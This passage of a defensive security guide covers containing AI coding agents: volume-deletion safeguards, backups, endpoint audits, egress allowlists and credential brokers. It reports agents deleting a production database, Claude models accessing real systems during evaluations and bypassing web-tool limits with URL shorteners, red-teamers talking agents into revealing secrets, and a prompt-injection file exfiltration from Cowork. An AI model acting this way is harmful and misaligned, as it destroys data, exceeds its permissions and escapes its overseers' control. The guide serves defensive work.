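The delay also applies only when a volume is deleted. Railway's staff told muckenhammer-create that it didn't apply to a wiped volume. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux describes asking an agent to install a new program with its own database. The agent instead gave the program the live database's address, and the program overwrote the data. Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't restore data after actions like this. `DROP TABLE` or a faulty migration would also bypass the delay, because neither deletes the volume.

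OAuth access, in contrast, can prevent a deletion. Abdelwahab recommends that agents use it through Railway's remote MCP server, and its access tokens expire after one hour, according to Railway's authentication guide. A user who approves access to only a staging project, or only member rights, probably blocks the request that PocketOS's agent sent. Neither OAuth nor the remote server was a response to the incident, since Railway (2026) introduced OAuth logins in January and its list of updates dates the server to April 17, a week before the deletion.

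According to Railway's documentation, the server's fixed set of tools now includes one that deletes backups and another that passes free-text requests to Railway's own agent. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he writes that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An earlier version was safer in this respect because Railway had deliberately left out delete tools. The documentation advises users to keep the server to non-critical environments where possible.

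As at AWS, an agent with a shell can bypass the MCP server. If an account token remains in a file, the agent can still call the API with `curl`. The server's default connection reuses the login that Railway's command-line program keeps on the machine, so an agent there can run that program with the user's own rights. Someone who switches to OAuth should also run `railway logout` and delete the old account tokens in the dashboard, where deletion takes effect immediately.

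### Backups in another place

Railway's volume backups are *copy-on-write* snapshots. A new snapshot shares its data with the live volume, and Railway stores extra data only as the two begin to differ. Frequent backups therefore take little extra storage, and they work well after a bad migration. They don't help if the volume is wiped, because that also deletes all its backups, a limitation Railway's *Backups* still lists. Long before PocketOS ran into this problem, a customer, tlonny, raised it in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny often wiped test volumes and worried about one day choosing the production volume by mistake.

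For comparison, Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups in separate vaults, from which customers can restore a lost volume.

Since May 2026, Railway has also offered point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL. The database continuously sends a log of its changes to a storage bucket, and the customer can restore a copy from any moment in roughly the last four weeks. A customer could therefore undo a `DROP TABLE` with almost no data loss. But Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that if someone deletes the project or the volume, only offsite logical dumps survive. The customer makes these exports of the database's contents with PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` program.

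The guide suggests a nightly job to make and upload the dump. If the job runs at 3 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., the bookshop loses 13 hours of orders. PocketOS's restorable copy was three months old.

The guide tells readers to create the bucket for the dumps in their own Railway project, but an account token could delete that bucket along with the database. Storage outside Railway, which the guide also mentions, is the better choice where coding agents are in use. The job's key for that storage should allow it to add files but not to delete or overwrite them, and no developer's machine should hold a key with broader permissions.

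In the manual method, a developer opens a tunnel to the live database, and the command-line program prints the password in the terminal. An agent on that machine could use both the tunnel and the password. The nightly job avoids this because it runs inside Railway.

The guide also recommends a restore drill, which involves loading the latest dump into an empty database, comparing the number of rows with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was. The drill should be run on a machine without an agent because the dump contains real customer data.

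### Confirmation that an agent cannot complete

Crane's first demand was that destructive operations require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name or approving the operation by text message or e-mail. These methods differ greatly in strength.

An agent can get the names from the API and type the right one itself. Having to type the name might still catch an honest mistake, for example if the name turned out to be `production-db`. An agent can also get past several of Railway's checks by itself. Railway's local MCP server shows a preview and then requires the parameter `confirm: true`, which the agent can supply. According to its source code, a version of Railway's command-line program released after the incident prompts for confirmation before deleting a volume, but `--yes` skips the prompt.

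If the user has turned on two-factor login, that program also asks for a two-factor code, which is harder for an agent to get. But it checks the code before sending an ordinary `volumeDelete` request that doesn't contain it. A caller who sends the request directly, as PocketOS's agent did, apparently skips the check. To prevent this, the API itself has to require the confirmation.

**Out-of-band confirmation** sends the question over a channel that the requesting program doesn't control. For a hosting service it could work like this:

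1. The API receives the request to delete a production volume and puts it on hold.
2. It sends a notice to an administrator's phone. The notice gives the project, the environment, the volume's name and size, and the token that made the request.
3. The administrator approves or rejects it there with a fingerprint or a hardware key. The approval covers this one request and expires after 15 minutes.
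4. After an approval, the API schedules the deletion with the usual 48-hour delay.

Confirming through an app on a separate phone is safer than by e-mail or text message. An agent on a laptop may be able to read e-mail through an open browser session, and many phones copy text messages to the owner's computer. Changing the registered phone or switching off the confirmation should require the same approval. Otherwise, an agent could do either of these first, just as it can switch off deletion protection in a cloud account before deleting something.

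At PocketOS, Crane thought the agent was working in staging, so he would very likely have rejected a request to delete the production database. If the request had contained only an ID such as `3d2c42fb`, he might have assumed that it belonged to the staging task and approved it.

The main objection, contained in Abdelwahab's post, is that Railway's customers have built pipelines on the promise that an authenticated request runs at once. Many pipelines create a temporary environment for each pull request and delete it afterwards, perhaps dozens of times a day. If a person had to approve every deletion, the pipelines would stall, and administrators would soon approve the notices without reading them, as users do with an agent's permission prompts. The rule should therefore apply only to production, where a company may delete a volume once or twice a year. A pipeline that has to delete one can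 wait for approval, as a deploy job waits for a required reviewer.

Delayed deletion doesn't break existing scripts or depend on anyone being awake, while requiring confirmation keeps the live site up. A host could delay every deletion and also require confirmation for those in production.

Neither would make it safe to leave an account token in a file, because the token can also read the variables of every service in the account, where applications usually keep their database passwords and payment keys. If an agent had copied these into its log or sent them to an attacker, it would not have deleted anything, so Railway would have had nothing to hold or restore.

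## Anthropic's misconfigured test environments in 2026: checking which endpoints an agent can reach

At PocketOS, Crane thought the agent was working only in staging. Anthropic similarly assumed that the environments where it tests its models' ability to attack computer systems had no internet access. In July 2026 it discovered that some were connected, and that Claude models had used the connection to gain unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

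Anthropic had told the models in these test environments to attack and had deliberately left out the safeguards it adds to released products, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would do such a thing. But the underlying mistake, assuming that an environment is isolated without testing whether it is, could happen anywhere.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environments, had left internet access open without either company knowing.

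Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with its own models, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious incident, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

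Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. If every run carried that risk independently, 1,000 runs would pass without an incident about 96% of the time, and a team could easily mistake that record for proof of isolation. Trying to open one web page from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed the connection. Anthropic says that checking all internet access paths beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

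The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat any server they found as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already gained access. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

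A known connection can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a search for unexpected connections would have found nothing wrong.

On October 9 Anthropic published the results of a wider review. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, some models had submitted forms on live websites despite instructions not to, and some had used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their web tools. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which retells a TechCrunch article, says Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is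 confident it can control and track the agents. The Tribune describes this only as an expansion of existing restrictions. Anthropic also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation.

A coding agent usually needs network access to contact its model and download packages, so its owner has to find out which connections exist and decide which to keep.

### How to run an endpoint audit

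Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recommends assuming that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until its containment is proven to prevent this. An **endpoint audit** can supply much of that proof by testing, from inside an environment, which servers and services the environment can connect to and log in to. The auditor should test only systems that the organisation owns or has permission to test, and should warn whoever monitors the network for intruders.

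1. List the intended destinations, with an address, a port and a reason for each. This comes before any testing, because people can usually think of a reason for a connection once they know that it works.
2. Open a session inside the agent's environment, as the agent's user and with the same environment variables. A test from the developer's own terminal may take a different route through the network.
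3. Try to connect to the organisation's servers on port 22 (SSH), 3389 (RDP), and 5985 and 5986 (WinRM). Common database ports are 5432 for PostgreSQL, 3306 for MySQL, 1433 for SQL Server, 27017 for MongoDB and 6379 for Redis.
4. Try the cloud metadata address, the cloud provider's control APIs and a few unrelated websites. Check also whether the environment can look up internal and public names.
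5. Wherever a connection works, look for a credential that the agent's account can use, and attempt a harmless login with it.
6. Compare the results with the list. Every difference needs either a repair or a written reason.
7. Repeat the audit after every network change, including a new VPN, firewall rule or container image.

The following script does most of step 3. Each line of `endpoints.txt` contains a label, an address and a port:

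```sh
# Run inside the agent's environment, as the agent's user
while read -r name host port; do
  if timeout 3 bash -c "</dev/tcp/$host/$port"
  then echo "$name: connected"
  else echo "$name: not connected (status $?)"
  fi
done < endpoints.txt
```

Status 124 means nothing answered within three seconds, which is typical of a firewall that silently drops traffic. Status 1 means the connection failed immediately. If the message is "connection refused", the request may well have reached the server when no program was listening, so the route could be open even though the service is off.

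The file should include one destination that has to work, such as the model vendor's API. If that fails, the test is probably broken. Some sandboxes send web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that makes requests on a program's behalf. A direct connection will then fail while `curl https://example.com` succeeds, so the audit should test both. It should also try IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, because some firewall rules cover only IPv4.

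The *cloud metadata address*, 169.254.169.254, is easy to forget. A virtual machine at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud can use this address to get information about itself, including temporary keys for any role attached to the machine. The request doesn't need a password and doesn't pass through the firewall at the edge of the company's network. Requesting the role's name, which isn't secret, is enough for the audit.

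Name resolution matters for two reasons. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, which a sealed environment should have been unable to find. Names ending in `.test` avoid such clashes because nobody can register them on the public internet. Lookups can also carry data out of an environment that blocks every other connection. A program can put a few characters of a secret into a name under an attacker's domain, and the company's own name server will forward the lookup to the attacker's server.

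The login tests should change nothing:

```sh
aws sts get-caller-identity              # which AWS role, if any
ssh -o BatchMode=yes shop-live true      # log in, do nothing, log out
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c 'SELECT current_user'
gh auth status                           # which GitHub login
```

`BatchMode` makes SSH fail instead of asking for a password. An unknown host key error doesn't count as a refusal, since SSH checks the key before it tries to log in. To find out what a login permits, an administrator should read the role's policies or the database's grants rather than attempt a deletion, which could succeed.

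### Eight endpoints at the bookshop

Suppose the bookshop has moved its agents to a Linux virtual machine at AWS, where they run under an account called `agent`. The team means the machine to reach only the model vendor, GitHub and a test database. Ann runs the audit, with the model vendor's API as the destination that has to work. She records the following:

| Endpoint | Intended? | Connects? | Usable credential? | What the credential permits |
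|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, port 443 | Yes | Yes | Token for the shop's repository | Pushing branches and opening pull requests |
| Test database, 5432 | Yes | Yes | Test login | Everything, on synthetic data |
| Live database, 5432 | No | Yes | None found | Nothing at present |
| Live web server, 22 | No | No, times out | Ann's old SSH key | A command line as `shopadmin` |
| Windows accounts server, 3389 and 5985 | No | Yes, on both | None found | Nothing at present |
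| Cloud metadata address, 80 | No | Yes | None needed | Getting temporary keys for the machine's role |
| AWS control APIs, 443 | No | Yes | Those temporary keys | Deleting any server or database in the account |
| An unrelated website, 443 | No | Yes | None needed | Sending data out |

Five of the six unintended endpoints accept connections. The live database accepts connections from the whole private network, which seemed safe when only web servers used that network. Someone created the machine's role so it could upload test reports, and gave it administrator rights to save time. Ann copied her SSH key to the new machine along with the rest of her home folder. She can't test the key from there, so she looks for the matching public key on the web server and finds it.

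Ann's "none found" result covers only the places she searched, and it could become outdated tomorrow if a colleague restores an old `.env` file with the live database's password.

### Which repairs come first

Ann should start with the row that meets all three conditions for harm, then consider how easily the missing condition could appear in the other rows.

1. Remove the role from the machine, or replace it with one that can only upload reports. With the present role, the agent could delete the live database without ever connecting to it. An administrator should also block the role's existing sessions, because their keys would otherwise keep working.
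2. Restrict outgoing connections. At the moment the agent, or a poisoned package that it installs, could send the GitHub token, the SSH key and the source code to any website.
3. Delete the SSH key and remove its public half from the web server. Only a firewall rule now prevents its use, and somebody could relax that rule for an unrelated reason.
4. Let the live database accept connections only from the web servers and the deploy pipeline.
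5. Close the Windows accounts server to the machine. It comes last because the agent has no login there, but the change takes only a few minutes.

Ann can also block the metadata address for the agent's account:

```sh
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -d 169.254.169.254 \
  -m owner --uid-owner agent -j REJECT
```

This rule normally disappears when the machine restarts unless somebody saves it, and it doesn't cover containers with their own network. The repeated audit should catch both problems. A start-up script could run the audit and keep the agent from launching if the audit reaches an unexpected endpoint.

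### Egress allowlists

For the second repair, the bookshop needs an **egress allowlist**, which blocks all outgoing connections except those to named destinations. A list of forbidden sites would be much weaker because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

An ordinary firewall filters by numerical address, which works badly for large services. GitHub and npm can change their addresses, and unrelated sites may share one. The bookshop therefore sets up a proxy on another machine, where the agent can't edit the list. The firewall lets the agent's account connect only to this proxy and the test database. With Squid, a widely used proxy program, the central rules could look like this:

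```text
acl agent_sites dstdomain api.anthropic.com github.com api.github.com registry.npmjs.org
acl web_port port 443
http_access allow agent_sites web_port
http_access deny all
```

The proxy also logs every request, including the ones it rejects. A request to an unknown domain may be the first sign of a prompt injection, or it may only be a package downloading part of itself from another server.

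Stolen data can still leave through a permitted domain. The Nx malware uploaded what it stole to GitHub, which would be on nearly any development team's list. The proxy normally can read only the site's name in an encrypted request, so it can't distinguish the bookshop's repository from an attacker's. Allowing all of `amazonaws.com` would be worse, since that includes storage any AWS customer can rent. Some companies have the proxy decrypt the traffic so that it can check the full address, but this gives the proxy access to every password and token that passes through and makes it a valuable target.

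URL shorteners, like those in Anthropic's October report, may also hide a link's destination from a filter that checks only the first address. In the bookshop's setup, the agent's program has to follow the redirect with a new request, which the proxy also checks. But if a service on the list fetches pages for its users, the proxy can check only the request to that service.

Allowlists also cause irritation. When an installation fails because a package needs a site that isn't on the list, somebody may add a wildcard to get it working. The team can reduce these failures by logging traffic for a week before blocking anything, provided the agent has no valuable credentials then. A company mirror of npm also helps, because the agent then needs only one address for its packages and can't publish anything to the public registry.

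### Closed ports and open routes

A port test gives a false sense of safety if the agent can reach the same system another way, most importantly through cloud control APIs. AWS's Session Manager can open a command line on a server whose port 22 is closed to everyone, because a program on the server keeps an outgoing connection to AWS. Some AWS databases also accept SQL commands through a web API, without a connection to port 5432. Both work over port 443 with an AWS login. The timeout in the web server's row of the bookshop's table would therefore offer little protection until Ann has dealt with the machine's role.

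On laptops, the results depend on when the test runs. Suppose Ann audits her laptop with the VPN off and finds that it can't reach the live database. An hour later she turns on the VPN to read an internal document, and the agent she started that morning can now connect to the database. She should run the audit both with the VPN off and with it on. The company could also give developers a VPN profile that has no route to production, which is more reliable than expecting them to remember the agent each time they connect.

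An **outbound tunnel** is a connection that a program opens from inside a network to an outside relay, which can then send traffic back in. Developers use products such as ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel to show a customer an unfinished website. As with Claude Code's Remote Control, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop a tunnel, but an egress allowlist does unless it includes the relay's domain.

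If Ann has an SSH tunnel from port 5433 on her own machine to the live database, a test of the database's address may time out even though `localhost:5433` still reaches it. The audit should therefore include local ports where programs are listening. On Linux, `sudo ss -tlnp` lists these ports and the program behind each, and `sudo ss -tnp` lists open connections.

### What US banks have changed

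Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened limits on their AI agents, according to *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a November 2026 Reuters report in Hindustan Times. The banks were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No bank had been affected, but several set up internal teams to check whether their systems had similar weaknesses.

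The banks are separating agents from critical systems and test environments from daily operations. They are also restricting the credentials agents receive, moving passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and limiting how long an agent can keep working. The time limit would not prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

Some of the other measures apply after a failure. Banks are studying how to detect when an agent starts using a human employee's login, and they are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it has started. Since a shutdown could interrupt loan processing or fraud detection, they are also testing substitute procedures for that work.

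The Reuters report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't name any bank that has taken these steps, so outsiders can't judge how widely or how well the banks have applied them. Three sources said that some of the controls already existed and that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them, but Reuters doesn't describe the tests.

### The federal guide of October 2026

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies abroad issued guidance on AI agents. Its core instruction, according to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, is to know exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access, and to update that inventory as things change. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, says that few federal agencies could produce such an inventory on demand. On October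 16, CISA, the NSA and the standards institute NIST published a voluntary guide for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this guide the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents, although the May guidance came earlier. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) more narrowly calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI model tests.

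NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence agent", but its definition is broad enough to describe a coding agent: a generative model with software that lets it use tools and act towards a goal. The agencies say that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Several of the technical ones fit a development environment well:

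- Apply least privilege to the agent's access (practice 1.1).
- Limit network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway (1.5).
- Expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently (1.8).
- Test the controls with people and AI systems before deploying them (1.9).

Practice 1.9 doesn't prescribe a method, and an endpoint audit covers only part of the practice. The agencies add that AI systems should do such testing only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. At the bookshop, that rules out asking the agent to look for everything it can reach while its machine still has an administrator's role. Ann should first run the fixed script and make the repairs.

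The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes two later recommendations that complement the audit. One is to place *canaries* in the environment. These are decoys, such as a fake login that no legitimate task requires, that set off an alarm when used. A canary can reveal a route missing from the list of endpoints, but only after something has used that route. The other recommendation is to check, after an incident, that egress allowlists, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

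The guide only partly covers prompt injection. Its central term, "control incident", refers to an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed, and a footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If an agent sends out a password because of a hidden instruction, that would therefore not normally be a control incident, even though the same allowlist could have stopped it.

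In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of Mitiga also makes this point, and adds that the guide recommends monitoring the model, its software, the host and the network but leaves out the identities and API tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is strong for coding agents, which often need working credentials, and weaker for a sealed test, which should contain none. At PocketOS, for example, an endpoint audit might have passed a connection to Railway as intended, since the company's systems ran there. Only the last two columns of the table would have recorded that a file held a token that could delete the production database.

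## OpenAI's and Anthropic's own designs: credentials held outside the agent's environment

When an audit finds a token like the one at PocketOS, the company can delete the file. But an agent whose job includes changing domains still needs a way to do it. A **credential broker** is a service outside the agent's environment that makes authenticated requests for the agent, so the agent never holds the credential. In some of their products, Anthropic and OpenAI both keep credentials out of the environment where an agent's commands run. Two open-source platforms, Terok and Agyn, do the same in different ways.

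### How agents give away secrets

An agent that can read a secret will often reveal it in response to a cleverly worded request. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, and most answered users in a chat service. The testers found tokens in git repositories, `.env` files, shell histories, environment variables and `.netrc`, a file where command-line programs look up passwords. They also found OAuth refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens.

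An agent with a shell can print every environment variable by running `env`. Security guides often recommend storing secrets there to keep them off the disk, and NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the owner's code runs in a container.

On some systems, network blocks stopped the testers from sending data out directly, so they asked for it in the chat and raised their demands gradually until the agent displayed its secrets. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network, so a colleague could use or collect those credentials.

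The owners had usually tried to prevent such behaviour with a written instruction, sometimes backed by a second model that checked the first. The testers got past these defences by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. These are selected examples from one company, which also publishes and recommends a sandbox. They are therefore better evidence of how agents leak secrets than of how often they do so.

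*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of 142 studies, found a similar weakness in the research literature, where most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. It lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among eleven open research challenges, and a broker is one attempt to set such a limit.

### One request through a broker

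Suppose the bookshop moves its site to a host that works as Railway did for PocketOS, with one API address for every operation and a token that permits them all. Ann wants her agent to add the address `gifts.example.com` for a Christmas promotion. The agent's virtual machine doesn't hold the host's token. It holds a session token that only the bookshop's broker accepts:

```sh
curl https://broker.example.com/hosting \
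  --header "Authorization: Bearer $SESSION_TOKEN" \
  --data '{"query": "mutation { domainAdd(service: \"shop\", domain: \"gifts.example.com\") { id } }"}'
```

The broker has a policy file that the agent can't edit:

```yaml
ann-agent:
  hosting:
    domainAdd:
      service: shop
      domain: "*.example.com"
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the call. The firewall lets its machine connect to the broker but not to the host.
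2. The broker checks the session token, which belongs to `ann-agent`, expires after an hour and works only from that machine.
3. The broker looks up the destination. In its settings, `/hosting` stands for one fixed address, so the agent can't have the real token sent to another server.
4. The broker reads the query and compares it with the policy. The query contains one operation, `domainAdd`, with a service and a domain that the policy allows.
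5. The broker gets the host's token from the secrets vault and puts it in place of the session token.
6. The broker forwards the call, and the host adds the domain.
7. The broker removes secrets from the reply, such as a login cookie or a header that repeats the token, and passes the rest to the agent.
8. The broker logs the agent's name, the operation, the domain and the result, without either token.

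The broker rejects a session token that has been copied to another machine. Malware on the agent's own machine could use the token until it expires, but only for operations the policy allows.

Step 7 is less dependable than the others. The broker can search the reply for the token it added, because it has the exact text, but it has no complete list of the database passwords a reply might contain. A search for typical patterns would miss some of them. The policy should therefore not allow operations that return secrets, such as listing a service's variables.

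### Why the broker must check the action

Suppose the bookshop's broker skipped step 4 and checked only the agent and the destination. After an error in staging, the agent might decide to delete a volume and send this query to the same address:

```text
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "VOLUME-ID") }
```

The broker would recognise `ann-agent`, confirm that `/hosting` is a permitted destination, add the token and forward the request. The request would then delete the live database, as happened at PocketOS. The broker would make the accident easier, because the agent wouldn't have to search for a token as PocketOS's agent did.

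| Query from `ann-agent` to the host | Broker that checks agent and destination | Broker that also checks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Add `gifts.example.com` | Forwards it | Forwards it |
| Delete the live volume | Forwards it | Refuses |
| List the variables of every service | Forwards it | Refuses |

The check has to cover the entire query, since one query of this type can contain several operations. A broker that only looked for the word `domainAdd` would allow a query that adds a domain and then deletes a volume. A safer design is for the agent to send only the new domain's name and for the broker to write the query itself from a template. Somebody then has to write a template for each operation, which gets tedious when there are many.

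### Anthropic's design for Claude Cowork

In its May 2026 post on containment, Anthropic describes a different arrangement for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works on the developer's machine, with the optional sandbox described earlier. Claude Cowork, a desktop program for general office work, has the strictest separation of credentials.

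Cowork's commands run in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine can access the workspace folder the user selects and a settings folder, but no other files on the host. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token with narrower rights for that session, and revoking this token leaves the user's login intact. An egress allowlist limits where the machine can connect. Administrators can also mount a folder so that Claude can change files in it but not delete them.

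Monitoring is the weak point, because the security software that many companies run on each computer to look for suspicious programs can't detect what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic has since loosened Cowork's design. In the first version, the program that exchanges messages with the model also ran in the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved this program to the host but still runs code in the virtual machine. It says the change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still limits what that code can read and reach. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to work with databases there. Servers on the host can use logins that the virtual machine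 lacks, so the tools they offer determine what the agent can do with those logins.

An outside report revealed a flaw in the allowlist. Cowork has to contact `api.anthropic.com` to work, so the proxy allowed that address. In the reported attack, a file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy let the upload through to the attacker's account because the address was permitted.

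Anthropic now runs another proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries that machine's session token. Claude can still upload files, but not with someone else's key. The bookshop's broker gets the same protection in step 5 if it always replaces any credential the agent sends.

The new proxy runs in the virtual machine, so an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would remain effective in that case, because they work from outside the machine's operating system.

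Most of this is the company's own description, though outsiders have checked parts of it by finding faults. Besides the upload route, they reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, three of which let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so anyone can inspect it. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox products lack detailed documentation, called the post a fantastic overview, but he was commenting on the post, not testing the products.

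Anthropic found that established components such as the virtual machine software held up, while its own allowlist proxy failed. A broker that the bookshop wrote itself would carry the same risk.

### OpenAI's persistent agents

OpenAI's published design concerns *persistent agents*, which stay running and respond to events without a developer starting each session. Several of these agents run on OpenClaw, the agent Huang had on his Raspberry Pi. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announces a version for companies. This version began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation and is one of the companies piloting it.

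According to Lin, OpenAI's agents have full access to codebases and plugins. One employee describes an agent called Androidclaw that can use the team's git history, GitHub and logs. When alerted to a broken build, it finds the pull request responsible and fixes the fault. The employee says it can also trace a problem from even a vague complaint, write a fix and merge it.

In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI names five parts of its design: trusted control-plane services, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and observability. A control plane is the software that starts agents and manages their settings and permissions. Observability means collecting logs and measurements of what a system is doing. An agent identity can serve the same purpose as the agent's separate AWS role at the bookshop.

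According to OpenClaw's documentation, many systems use the same process to hold credentials and run the shell. Putting that process in a virtual machine protects the host, but the agent's commands still run next to the credentials. OpenClaw therefore separates a trusted gateway from the untrusted execution of commands, which a company can move to another machine. The project also says that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, adopted the same separation of credentials in 2026.

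The Codex sandbox alone doesn't hide secrets on a laptop. Codex's commands can read most of the user's files outside the project folder, and OpenAI acknowledges that these may include configuration files with API keys. By default, the commands can write only in the project folder and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, so they can't upload a key directly.

OpenAI also describes a way around that restriction. An agent could alter the project's copy of Prettier, a code formatter, and the change might not appear in git. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the altered code would run outside the sandbox.

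In Codex's cloud version, as OpenAI documented it in early 2026, a set-up script runs first and can use secrets, for example to download private packages. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access. This is simpler than a broker and works well for secrets that only the installation needs. It doesn't help an agent that has to call a live service later, and a carelessly written set-up script could still save a copy of a token in a file.

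OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing shouldn't be the only means of containing highly capable models.

These accounts come from OpenAI and a project it started, and an employee's praise for an agent's usefulness isn't evidence that the agent is secure. Lin presents OpenClaw Enterprise as ready for internal pilots before its first full release. Outside researchers have found a weakness in a different OpenAI agent, which labelled GitHub issues and provided a path towards Codex's npm package.

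### Where Terok and Agyn keep the secret

Terok comes from a research centre in Görlitz, Germany. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) assume that the agent may be hostile and try to keep everything valuable outside its container. Terok stores secrets encrypted on the host, protected by the computer's security chip if it has one. When a program in the container contacts an outside service, a proxy inserts the real secret into the request.

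Terok keeps even the language model's key out of the agent's program, although the program needs that key at every step. Vyskočil and colleagues point to a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, that tried to steal such keys.

With Terok, the agent pushes code changes to a separate copy of the repository on the host, and the user decides what to forward to the real one. The agent can therefore commit without anyone supervising each step. For other services, the paper describes a list of permitted destinations but no check of individual actions. If the stored key can delete a volume and the destination is on the list, the proxy could supply the key for a request to delete it.

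*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform for companies that run many agents. The agents run on Kubernetes in *pods*, groups of containers that work together. The agent has one container, and each of its MCP servers has its own, called a *sidecar*. Agyn puts a secret only into the container that needs it, usually a sidecar, and never into the agent's container. The containers share a local network connection but not their files or processes.

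Each Agyn agent also gets its own certificate when it starts. Other services use the certificate to identify the agent, and they refuse its requests unless a policy permits them. Agyn stops the agent after five idle minutes (the default) and deletes its network identity.

An Agyn sidecar works like a small broker. At the bookshop, it could hold the host's token and offer only an `add_domain` tool, so the agent would have no way to request a deletion. This makes the sidecar a better fit than Terok's proxy for a token with too many rights. But the sidecar has to process the agent's input while holding the secret. If its MCP server has a flaw that lets a caller run commands, the agent could read that server's token, though not those in other sidecars. Terok's proxy can work with less code that handles agent input alongside a secret, so it is a good choice when the service issues narrow tokens.

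1Password, the password manager, has a third arrangement for Codex. According to Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation*, 1Password gives a secret to an authorised process at run time, after the user approves, without writing it to disk or showing it to the model. Here the running program does receive the secret, so an agent that wrote the program could have added a line that prints the secret or sends it elsewhere. The arrangement prevents careless copies but gives less protection against an agent that follows an attacker's instructions.

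| Design | Where the agent's commands run | Where the real secret is meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The host's keychain |
| Codex cloud | Container run by OpenAI | Removed before the agent starts |
| 1Password with Codex | The developer's environment | Memory of the program that uses it |
| Terok | Container on the user's computer | Encrypted store on the host; a proxy adds it to requests |
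| Agyn | The agent's container in a pod | A neighbouring container in the same pod |

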